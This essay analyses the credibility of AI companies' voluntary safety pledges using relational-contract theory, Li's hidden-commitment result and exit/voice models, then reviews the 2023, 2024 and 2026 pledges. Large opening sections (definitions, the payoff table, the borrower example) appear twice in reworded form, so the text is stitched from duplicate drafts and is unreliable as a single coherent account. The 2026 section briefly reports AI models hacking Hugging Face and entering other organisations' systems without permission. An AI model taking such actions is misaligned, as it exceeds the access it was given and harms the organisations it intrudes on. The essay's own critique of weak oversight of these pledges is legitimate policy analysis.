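# Safety promises that cannot be checked, binding rules, and the option to leave

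## What makes a promise credible when no one can check it

A safety promise is a statement by a powerful party that it will not do something it could profit from. Governments make such promises to one another about weapons, ethnic majorities make them to minorities about rights, and AI companies make them to governments, their own staff and the public. Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, announces that it will not release a model it finds dangerous. The company runs the tests, reads the results and decides what counts as dangerous, so outsiders have little to go on besides the announcement. The company also loses money every month that it withholds a finished model while a rival sells one.

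An announcement like this is a pledge, meaning a public promise of future conduct that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The company is the dominant party, the side that makes the promise and could profit from breaking it. Whoever depends on the promise is the weaker party (or a minority, where others can outvote it inside a shared body or state). How credible the pledge is depends on what the company would gain by breaking it, who would find out, whether they could penalize the company, and who could leave. Economists worked out a good part of this while studying bonuses and supply contracts.

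### Public, observable, verifiable, binding

A promise is public if its wording is openly available, even if no one can see whether it is kept. Conduct is observable if the weaker party can see whether the dominant party keeps its promise, and verifiable if someone can prove a breach to an outsider such as a court, an auditor or an inspector. Watson (2021) makes the same distinction in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, where all the parties see what is "commonly observed" but information is "verifiable" only if an external enforcer has it too.

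In an ordinary office, a manager and a worker may both know that the worker did an excellent job without being able to prove it to a judge. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, start from this situation. The firm has promised a bonus for good work, but the work is too subtle for a third party to assess, so the firm can always claim that the worker did badly and keep the money.

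A promise is binding when some body or rule can penalize the dominant party without its consent at the time. Whether anyone can check the promise is a separate question. Two states can sign a legally binding treaty against a class of weapons but provide for no inspectors, so neither can see into the other's laboratories. If a company says it will never sell a certain product and then sells it, everybody knows within the day, but nobody can do anything about it in court unless a contract or a statute covers the matter. The pledge about dangerous models is in a worse position than either. Outsiders see the release but not the test results, so they can't tell whether the release broke the promise.

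One remedy is to promise only things that outsiders can prove. Baker and his co-authors illustrate the drawback with the food company H.J. Heinz, which paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services before receiving them. The earnings figure was verifiable, but it was a poor measure of what the company wanted. A safety promise that rests on one provable test score can be gamed in the same way.

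Informal promises avoid this problem. As Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) explain in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, a formal contract needs terms that the parties can write down in advance and a third party can verify afterwards, while an informal one can rest on things that only the parties see or that would be too expensive to spell out. But no third party can enforce an informal promise of this kind, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that whoever made it must gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

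### When keeping a promise pays

Economists call an arrangement that lives off the value of the future relationship a relational contract. A small calculation shows how one works.

Suppose the dominant party earns v in each period (say, a year) while the relationship lasts, and w in each period after it ends. A breach brings a one-off gain of g. The weaker party catches a breach with probability p and, if it does, ends the relationship for good. The number d, between 0 and 1, measures how much the dominant party cares about the future. If d = 0.9, an income of 100 next year is worth 90 to it today.

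A breach brings in g now. With probability p it also costs v − w in every later period. The first of those losses counts for d times its size, the next for d², the next for d³, and the series d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1−d). With probability 1 − p nobody notices and life goes on as before. So the dominant party keeps its word if

g ≤ p × d/(1−d) × (v − w).

The left side is the temptation to breach, and the right side is the expected loss from giving in to it. If a single breach isn't worthwhile, repeated breaches aren't either, because the party faces the same comparison every period.

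Suppose v = 10, w = 4, d = 0.9 and g = 20. The factor d/(1−d) is 9, so losing 1 in every future period is as bad as losing 9 today.

| Situation | p | w | Expected cost of a breach | Promise, against a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker party sees every breach | 1 | 4 | 54 | holds |
| It sees three breaches in ten | 0.3 | 4 | 16.2 | fails |
| It sees three in ten, and its departure leaves the dominant party with nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 27 | holds |
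| It sees every breach, but the dominant party has a good substitute | 1 | 8 | 18 | fails |
| It sees three in ten, and a court can impose a fine of 50 that someone proves one time in ten | 0.3 | 4 | 16.2 + 5 = 21.2 | holds |

The break-even chance of detection in the first two rows is 20/54, or about 37%, so the weaker party doesn't need to see even half of what the dominant party does, provided that the dominant party has enough to lose. In the fourth row, the promise fails even though the weaker party sees everything. The fine in the last row, 50 at one chance in ten, adds only 5 to the expected cost of breaking the promise. That wouldn't deter anyone from taking 20 on its own, but it is enough here because the relationship already supplies most of the deterrent.

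These numbers are illustrative, but the structure behind them is standard. Levin (2003) studied self-enforced contracts in general, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), which compares two research traditions on incentives, restates the bound from his model. A discretionary bonus can vary by at most d/(1−d) times the difference between what the two parties produce together per period and what they would produce after a split. Levin's bound includes no detection probability or fine, and it uses both parties' joint surplus, whereas the illustration counts only the dominant party's income. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives a general theorem that, when monitoring never misses, both sides can comply in equilibrium above some level of patience. With the numbers above, that level is a d of about 0.77. But the same repeated game may also have an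 equilibrium in which nobody expects the promise to hold and it is broken.

The simple condition leaves out several things, and most of them make promises weaker.

Evidence is noisy, but the calculation assumes that the weaker party sometimes misses a breach and never mistakes honest behaviour for one. Levin (2000), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that when one side judges performance privately, a self-enforced agreement has to include some chance of a break-up even if everyone behaves as agreed. Suppose that the weaker party catches half of all breaches. A party that breaches can then expect to lose 27, and the promise holds. If the weaker party also has a one-in-ten chance per period of leaving an honest partner, the expected loss drops to about 11. Honest behaviour now gives less protection against a break-up, and the relationship is worth less because it may end without a breach.

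The condition also assumes that a company or state is a single decision-maker with a long future, but the person in charge may expect to leave soon. A chief executive who has a one-in-four chance of leaving each year, and who cares nothing for what happens afterwards, has an effective d of 0.675 instead of 0.9. Even if detection is certain, the expected loss from a breach is then only about 12.5, compared with a gain of 20. A promise that was credible when it was signed may also stop being credible after a power shift, which is a change in relative strength that lets the dominant party gain more or risk less by a breach.

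### Commitments that outsiders cannot see

In the calculation, the weaker party knows all the numbers, but in practice it rarely knows how tempted the other side is to break its promise. Some companies that pledge restraint may have bound themselves quite tightly, with a board that would actually block a release, while others have not, and from outside their pledges look identical. Does a company benefit from binding itself if outsiders can't tell that it has?

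Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, proves that commitment power others cannot see gives a promise no credibility in a one-off deal. In the paper's running example, a borrower publicly offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower later repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court seizes her assets and gives them to the investor, so the more she has to lose, the more committed she is to repaying. Everyone can read the contract, and only the size of her assets is secret.

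When the investor knows that the borrower's assets are large, the borrower offers 50% interest, receives an investment of 0.5 (in the model's units), and ends up with 0.25. A borrower with assets of only 0.1 can't credibly promise more than about 9% interest and ends up with about 0.083. Li shows that when the assets are secret, every borrower ends up with about 0.083, including the rich one who would certainly have repaid.

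A rich borrower cannot stand out by promising higher interest, because a poor borrower who isn't going to pay it can copy the offer at no cost. The two types therefore make the same offer. One possible outcome is that both offer 50%, the rich repay and the poor default. If the investor thinks that four borrowers in five are rich, he puts in 0.2. The rich borrower then earns 0.1, which is more than 0.083.

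But this arrangement is unstable. If a borrower unexpectedly offers slightly under 20% and the investor trusts her fully, he will still put in almost 0.2. A rich borrower then keeps about 0.16, because she pays much less interest. A poor borrower defaults either way, so the lower rate doesn't help her, and the slightly smaller loan leaves her worse off. The investor can therefore infer that the lower offer comes from a rich borrower, so every rich borrower wants to make it and the old arrangement ends. The lower rate can't become the new norm either, because poor borrowers, no longer hidden among rich ones at the old rate, would copy the offer and default. The only stable terms are those that even the poorest borrower would honour.

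Much depends on how the investor interprets a surprising offer. Li uses a standard rule called the Intuitive Criterion, under which the investor never attributes such an offer to a type of borrower who would lose by making it no matter what the investor believed. Without this rule, many other outcomes are possible, some of them better for everyone. Under the rule, the result also holds for penalties that compensate no one, such as a statutory fine on a government agency that fails to pay a supplier, and for investors who can refuse to deal. If the worst type's terms are worse for the borrower than no deal, the market shuts down, and even trustworthy borrowers get no deal.

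Li's policy conclusion is that "only measures that improve the worst case have value". A credit rating helps because investors can rule out the possibility that a borrower is as weak as those in the bands below. Each borrower then gets the terms that the weakest borrower in her band deserves. Applying this to safety pledges is an analogy, but I think it suggests that a company can't expect credit for good intentions that outsiders can't check.

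## What makes a promise credible when no one can check it

A safety promise is a statement by a powerful party that it will not do something it could profit from. Governments make such promises to one another about weapons, ethnic majorities make them to minorities about rights, and AI companies make them to governments, their own staff and the public. Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) announces that it will not release a model it finds dangerous. The company runs the tests, reads the results and decides what counts as dangerous, so outsiders have little more than the announcement to judge by. The company also loses money every month it withholds a finished model while a rival sells one.

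An announcement like this is a pledge, a public promise of future conduct that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The company is the dominant party because it makes the promise and could profit from breaking it. Whoever depends on the promise is the weaker party (or a minority, where others can outvote it inside a shared body or state). The pledge's value depends on what the company would gain by breaking it, who would find out, whether they could penalize the company, and who could leave. Economists worked out a good part of how these factors matter while studying bonuses and supply contracts.

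### Public, observable, verifiable, binding

A promise is public if its words are openly available, even if no one can see whether it is kept. Conduct is observable if the weaker party can see whether the dominant party keeps its word, and verifiable if someone can prove a breach to an outsider such as a court, an auditor or an inspector. Watson (2021) makes the same distinction in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, where all the parties see what is "commonly observed" but information is "verifiable" only if an external enforcer has it too.

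Even in an ordinary office, a manager and a worker may both know that the worker did an excellent job, yet neither could prove it to a judge. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) starts from this situation. The firm has promised a bonus for good work, but the work is too subtle for a third party to assess, so the firm can always claim that the worker did badly and keep the money.

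A promise is binding when some body or rule can penalize the dominant party without its consent at the time. Whether anyone can check the promise is a separate matter. A treaty against a class of weapons can legally bind two states yet provide for no inspectors, so that neither can see into the other's laboratories. Conversely, if a company says it will never sell a certain product and then sells it, everybody knows within the day, but nobody can do anything about it in court unless a contract or a statute covers the matter. With the pledge about dangerous models, outsiders see the release but not the test results, so they can't tell whether the release broke the promise.

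Promises are easier to believe if they cover only what outsiders can prove, but a provable measure can still be manipulated. Baker and colleagues give the example of the food company H.J. Heinz, which paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying in advance for services they had not yet received. An auditor could have verified the earnings figure, but it was a poor measure of what the company wanted. A safety promise that rests on one provable test score could be manipulated in the same way.

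*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) compares formal contracts with informal promises. A formal contract needs terms that the parties can write down in advance and a third party can verify afterwards. An informal promise can depend on things that only the parties see, or that would cost too much to spell out in advance. Because no third party can enforce such a promise, it has to be self-enforcing, which means that whoever makes it must gain more by keeping it than by breaking it.

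### When keeping a promise pays

Economists call an arrangement that lives off the value of the future relationship a relational contract. A small calculation gives the idea.

Suppose the dominant party earns v in each period while the relationship lasts and w in each period after it ends. A breach brings it a one-off gain of g. The weaker party catches a breach with probability p and, if it does, ends the relationship for good. The dominant party's concern for the future is measured by d, a number between 0 and 1. If d = 0.9, an income of 100 in the next period is worth 90 now.

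A breach brings in g now. With probability p it also costs v − w in every later period. The first of those losses counts for d times its size, the next for d², the next for d³, and the series d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1−d). With probability 1 − p nobody notices and life goes on as before. So the dominant party keeps its word if

g ≤ p × d/(1−d) × (v − w).

The left side is what the party gains from a breach, and the right side is what it expects to lose. If a single breach isn't worthwhile, repeated breaches aren't either, because the party faces the same comparison every period.

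Suppose v = 10, w = 4, d = 0.9 and g = 20. The factor d/(1−d) is then 9, so losing 1 in every future period is as bad as losing 9 today.

| Situation | p | w | Expected cost of a breach | Promise, against a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker party sees every breach | 1 | 4 | 54 | holds |
| It sees three breaches in ten | 0.3 | 4 | 16.2 | fails |
| It sees three in ten, and its departure leaves the dominant party with nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 27 | holds |
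| It sees every breach, but the dominant party has a good substitute | 1 | 8 | 18 | fails |
| It sees three in ten, and someone can prove one breach in ten to a court that imposes a fine of 50 | 0.3 | 4 | 16.2 + 5 = 21.2 | holds |

The break-even chance of detection in the first two rows is 20/54, or about 37%. The weaker party doesn't need to see even half of what happens, provided that the dominant party has enough to lose. In the fourth row, the weaker party sees everything and the promise still fails. The fine in the last row, 50 at a one-in-ten chance, adds only 5 to the expected loss. That would not deter anyone from taking 20 on its own, but it is enough here because the relationship already supplies most of the deterrent.

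These numbers are illustrative, but the structure behind them is standard. Levin (2003) studied self-enforced contracts in general, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), which compares two research traditions on incentives, restates the bound from his model. A discretionary bonus can vary by at most d/(1−d) times the difference between what the two parties produce together per period and what they would produce after a split. The bound includes no detection probability or fine, and it uses the joint surplus of both sides, whereas the illustration counts only the dominant party's income. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives a general theorem that, when monitoring never misses, both sides can comply in equilibrium if their patience is above some threshold. With the numbers above, that threshold is a d of about 0.77. Compliance is still not guaranteed,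 because the same repeated game may also have an equilibrium in which nobody expects the promise to be kept and it is broken.

The simple condition leaves out several things, and most of them make promises weaker.

Noisy evidence can lead the weaker party to miss a breach or to see one that never happened, but the calculation allows only for the first error. Levin (2000), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that when the parties observe performance privately, a self-enforced agreement involves some chance of a break-up even if everyone behaves as agreed. Suppose that the weaker party catches half of all breaches. The expected loss from a breach is then 27, and the promise holds. If there is also a one-in-ten chance per period that the weaker party leaves a partner who has kept the promise, the figure drops to about 11. It drops because honest behaviour now protects less against a break-up,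 and because a relationship that may end for no good reason is worth less.

The condition also assumes that a company or a state is a single decision-maker with a long future, but the person in charge may expect to leave soon. A chief executive who has a one-in-four chance of leaving each year, and who cares nothing for what happens afterwards, has an effective d of 0.675 instead of 0.9. Even certain detection then counts for only about 12.5 against the 20. A promise that was credible when signed may also stop being credible after a power shift, a change in relative strength that lets the dominant party gain more or risk less by a breach.

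### Commitments that outsiders cannot see

In the calculation, the weaker party knows all the numbers, but in practice it rarely knows how tempted the other side is to break its promise. One company that pledges restraint may have a board that would really block a release, while another has no such constraint, and the two pledges look identical from outside. Does the first company benefit from its tighter constraint if outsiders can't see it?

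Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, proves that commitment power doesn't help if it is hidden, at least in a one-off deal of a fairly general kind. In the paper's main example, a borrower publicly offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower later repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court seizes her assets and gives them to the investor, so the more she has to lose, the more committed she is. Everyone can read the contract, but the size of her assets is secret.

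When the investor knows that the borrower's assets are large, the borrower offers 50% interest, the investor puts in 0.5 (in the model's units), and the borrower ends up with 0.25. A borrower with assets of only 0.1 can't credibly promise more than about 9% interest and ends up with about 0.083. When the assets are secret, every borrower ends up with about 0.083, including the rich one who would certainly have repaid.

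A rich borrower cannot stand out by promising higher interest, because a poor borrower will copy the offer, which costs him nothing if he isn't going to repay. The two types therefore make the same offer. One possibility is that both offer 50%, the rich repay and the poor default. If the investor thinks that four in five borrowers are rich, he puts in 0.2. The rich borrower then earns 0.1, which is more than 0.083.

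But this arrangement is not stable. Suppose a borrower unexpectedly offers slightly under 20%. If the investor trusts her fully, he will still put in almost 0.2, and a rich borrower now keeps about 0.16 because she pays much less interest. A poor borrower gains nothing from the lower rate, since she defaults either way, and the slightly smaller loan leaves her worse off. The investor therefore concludes that the lower offer comes from a rich borrower, so every rich borrower wants to make it and the old arrangement ends. The lower offer can't replace it, because a poor borrower who can no longer hide among rich ones at the old rate would copy the new offer and default. The only stable terms are those that even the poorest borrower would honour.

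That argument depends heavily on what the investor infers from an offer. Li uses a standard rule, the Intuitive Criterion, under which the investor never attributes an unexpected offer to a type of borrower who would lose by making it, whatever the investor believed. Without this rule, many other outcomes are possible, some of them better for everyone. The rule also allows Li to extend the result to penalties that compensate no one, such as a statutory fine on a government agency that fails to pay a supplier, and to investors who can refuse to deal at all. If the worst type's terms are worth less to the borrower than no deal, the market shuts down, even for trustworthy borrowers.

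Li's policy lesson is that "only measures that improve the worst case have value". A credit rating helps because investors can infer from it that a borrower is not among the weaker ones in lower bands. Each borrower then gets the terms that the weakest borrower in her band deserves. By analogy, this suggests that outsiders would trust a company's safety pledge about as far as they would trust the same words from the least constrained company that could have issued them. A company that wants credit for private virtue would therefore get little extra trust for it.

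The result is seriously limited because it covers only a single deal. Li notes that earlier papers on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion, possibly because a continuing relationship has value that a single deal doesn't, or because their authors chose among equilibria differently. So a hidden commitment might still bring some benefit over a long enough record.

### Exit in two directions

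Two rows of the table depend on w, the dominant party's income after the relationship ends. If the weaker party's departure would leave the dominant party with nothing, exit works as a punishment and strengthens the promise. A good outside option for the dominant party weakens the promise, and no amount of transparency makes up for that.

Baker and colleagues found the second effect in contracts whose enforceable part works almost perfectly. No informal promise on top of such a contract can survive, because a firm that breaks the promise falls back on an arrangement that suits it well enough. A decent rule can therefore displace a better informal agreement. They also found the opposite in some cases, where a more accurate formal measure makes the continuing relationship more valuable and so gives the firm more to lose. In the symbols above, a rule can raise w or raise v, and theory alone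 doesn't settle which.

Ownership matters for the same reason. A firm that owns what its employee produces keeps the goods even if it cheats her of a bonus, but a firm that buys from an independent supplier must still pay at least what another buyer would to get them, as Baker and colleagues point out.

The terms usually used for the weaker side's choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book on declining firms, organisations and states. Dissatisfied members can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change things by complaining, protesting or voting ("voice"). Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean the attachment that makes some people stay and speak up when they could leave.

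*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) treats this as a game. A government has taken a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave and get E, put up with the loss and get 0 (the paper's different sense of "loyalty"), or protest, which reduces whatever she ends up with. If she stays, the government gains L. It gives the benefit back only when L is greater than 1, meaning it values her staying more than the benefit, and E is greater than 0, meaning she really would leave. If the government moves first, it won't take the benefit from such a citizen, which amounts to an unspoken, self-enforcing promise.

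We can therefore infer very little from citizens' silence, since they may be quiet either because they could leave and don't need to protest or because they can't leave and don't bother. Clark and colleagues observe that East Germans looked loyal for decades, until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. Once they could leave, they protested in the streets, and it became clear that the government depended on them, though it had seemed indifferent to them.

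Schoppa (2022) argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that this goes too far. People with no way out can also become powerful, because they have every reason to organise, and the game overlooks this by assuming that they can already act together. On his account, the most dangerous position is in the middle, where leaving is easy enough that the loudest critics go but too hard for the threat of leaving to worry anyone in charge. This seems right as far as it goes, since much of politics consists of forming a group that can bargain as one. For instance, a single employee who quits an AI company barely changes w, but a large part of the staff leaving together might change it substantially.

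Hirschman came to think that he had understated the importance of voice. His later essay *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980) observes that customers leave over an ugly car but complain about an unsafe one, because safety affects the public interest and some people find it rewarding to fight for that. Complaints also give a supplier details that it doesn't get when a customer leaves quietly. And if unhappy customers only circulate among equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so constant exit punishes none of them.

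### What the weaker party can do

The simplest response is to trust the promise. This is sensible when the condition holds by a wide margin, as in the first row of the table, and it avoids the burden of the measures described below.

A party that is less sure of a promise can hedge by staying in the relationship while protecting itself in case the promise fails. The investor in Li's example hedges by putting in 0.2 instead of 0.5 because one borrower in five might default. Hedging has drawbacks for both sides. Baker and colleagues describe independent suppliers who work on making their product more valuable to other buyers purely to bargain harder with their current one. This protects the suppliers, but some of their effort may do nothing for the relationship.

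It can also demand checks. In the example, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 38% is enough to make the promise credible, so even a modest right to inspect may help a great deal. The demand also helps test intentions, because letting inspectors in can serve as a costly signal, an act that a party planning to break its promise would lose too much by copying. A secret constraint cannot serve as such a signal, even if the party adopted it sincerely.

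Leaving punishes the dominant party only if that party loses something it values when others leave. Those who leave also give up the chance to complain from inside, so leaving tends to make sense only after complaining has failed, unless they have somewhere much better to go.

The last response is to resist before the promise is broken. A weaker party that expects power to shift against it, as a minority in a newly independent state may (Croatia in 1991 is an example), has to compare a fight now with a fight later on worse terms. Resisting early looks irrational from outside because the dominant party has kept its word so far and may sincerely mean to keep it, but that sincerity offers little protection if the weaker party can't check the promise and nobody will be able to enforce it after the shift.

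## AI companies' pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies have made three large safety pledges to governments in a little over three years. President Biden's White House collected the first in July 2023, the governments of Britain and South Korea the second in May 2024, and President Trump's White House the third in September 2026. The companies have much the same incentive to break each pledge, since safety work costs money and takes time, which is the greater loss for a company racing its competitors. The pledges differ mostly in how much an outsider can check.

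### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to look for dangers in their own models by attacking them (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what models can and can't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

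The White House presented these commitments as a stopgap. It promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation in its announcement, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies agreed to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team resolved the rest through discussion. A company got a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator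 described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, took the top six places. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored full marks, because the highest possible average is then 20.8%.)

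A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights very well but had good reasons to keep its arrangements private could score zero, and so would a company that did nothing. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, which matters more than any company's place in the ranking. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments or to inform the public about them. Some 17 months after the first signatures, researchers who had read hundreds of documents still couldn't establish whether most signatories had kept their promise about security.

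Eight companies scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Nobody will try to claim a secret reward, so the lack of public evidence is a fairly good sign that these companies offered none. A lack of public evidence about security is a much weaker sign that a company did nothing, because it may keep its measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more without that risk.

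A point does not prove that a company kept its promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The average score for labelling AI-made content was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no sound or images, so had nothing to label. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

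It is also unclear how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better from the start. If so, some of the apparent compliance came from companies promising to do what they already did. The researchers recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

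### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second pledge dealt with part of this problem. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, and others had joined by February 2025 (British government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The signatories were more international than in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the French company Mistral AI, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Gulf, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and China's Zhipu alongside the large American firms.

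Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it measures the risks of its most advanced models. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to name the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and the details were due before a summit in France in early 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

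Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework by a certain date. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025, around the time of the French summit. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the signatories that haven't published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* at one point named seven: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR later removed Nvidia but kept the other six. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

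The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed companies that had published frameworks as well as those that had not. In February 2025 it concluded that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the promise. This is a strict test, since a company with a decent framework fails if one promised element is missing.

These are the documented breaches, and they mostly concern paperwork. The more important promise, not to build or release a model that is too dangerous, is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and does its own testing. It can comply by setting the thresholds high, and if it does cross one, outsiders will probably learn of it only if the company or someone inside tells them. (Anthropic's own promise to stop if its safeguards fell short, which is older than the Seoul text, had the same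 weakness.)

At the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The promise failed even though the institute knew whether it had access. The institute had no way to penalize the companies for withholding it.

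### The White House accord of September 2026

The third pledge followed a summer in which three AI companies reported security or testing incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* adds that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own.

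On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Five of these companies had also signed in 2023, as had Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign this time.

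The signatories agreed to put in place four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, above all around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
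3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

This specifies who should do the checking more concretely than the 2023 text does. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything. Better audits would help directors who want to know what is going on, while the public would learn little beyond the fact that there is an auditor. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

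The accord contains no penalty. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump answered that it was "morally" binding, and that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the commitments as voluntary. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, links Trump's phrase to the lack of any formal enforcement mechanism. A moral commitment can still have some force. Six well-known executives signed the text alongside the president, and they would be embarrassed if one of their companies openly ignored it, but only if someone found out.

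The signatories wrote of later legislation only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". They added that they would carry out the controls whether or not the law required it.

The accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. The wording varies from item to item in the White House statement, which the broadcaster CNA (2026) quotes.

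| Deadline | Step | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | the companies "agreed" to do it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | the companies "agreed" to do it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | the companies "committed" to it |
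| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | the companies "will aim to" do it |

Each company promised to have an auditor by 1 January, but only to aim for its board committee to meet by 1 February. The weakest wording applies to the committee meeting, the only step in which anyone reviews whether the company is complying. The order of the steps is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

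Still, the dates are an improvement, because journalists can ask six companies in January who their auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. They had no question this simple to ask under the 2023 commitments or the first version of the accord.

### The case for pledges, and the replies

The most obvious advantage of pledges is speed. The companies signed a one-page text at the end of a White House meeting, and a little over nine weeks later the text had deadlines. Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas.

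A pledge is also easier to change than a statute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the fullest case for the accord. It argues that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive for such a fast-moving technology, while companies under the accord can adapt their controls and choose an auditor who understands them without waiting for the government to license one. It also argues that, after an accident, a record of audits would help courts tell a reckless company from an unlucky one that had followed the best practice of the time.

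But flexible wording is often vague. The first layer calls for "robust" controls, and the Cato Institute itself asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are robust, whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, what sanctions the government could use, and what would happen if a new developer never signed. It worries as much about an executive branch with too much discretion as about one that does nothing, and mentions that the government had already used export controls against Anthropic's models. When a promise is vague and has no stated penalty, the public is unsure what it is owed and companies are unsure what might happen to them.

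An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason not to upset the company that chose it. Such audits can still have value. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to standards written by others and can face legal consequences for a bad audit. Under the accord, the AI companies will write the standards together, and each will choose who applies them.

Critics also fear that pledges delay laws. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, called the technology industry's self-regulation "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms.

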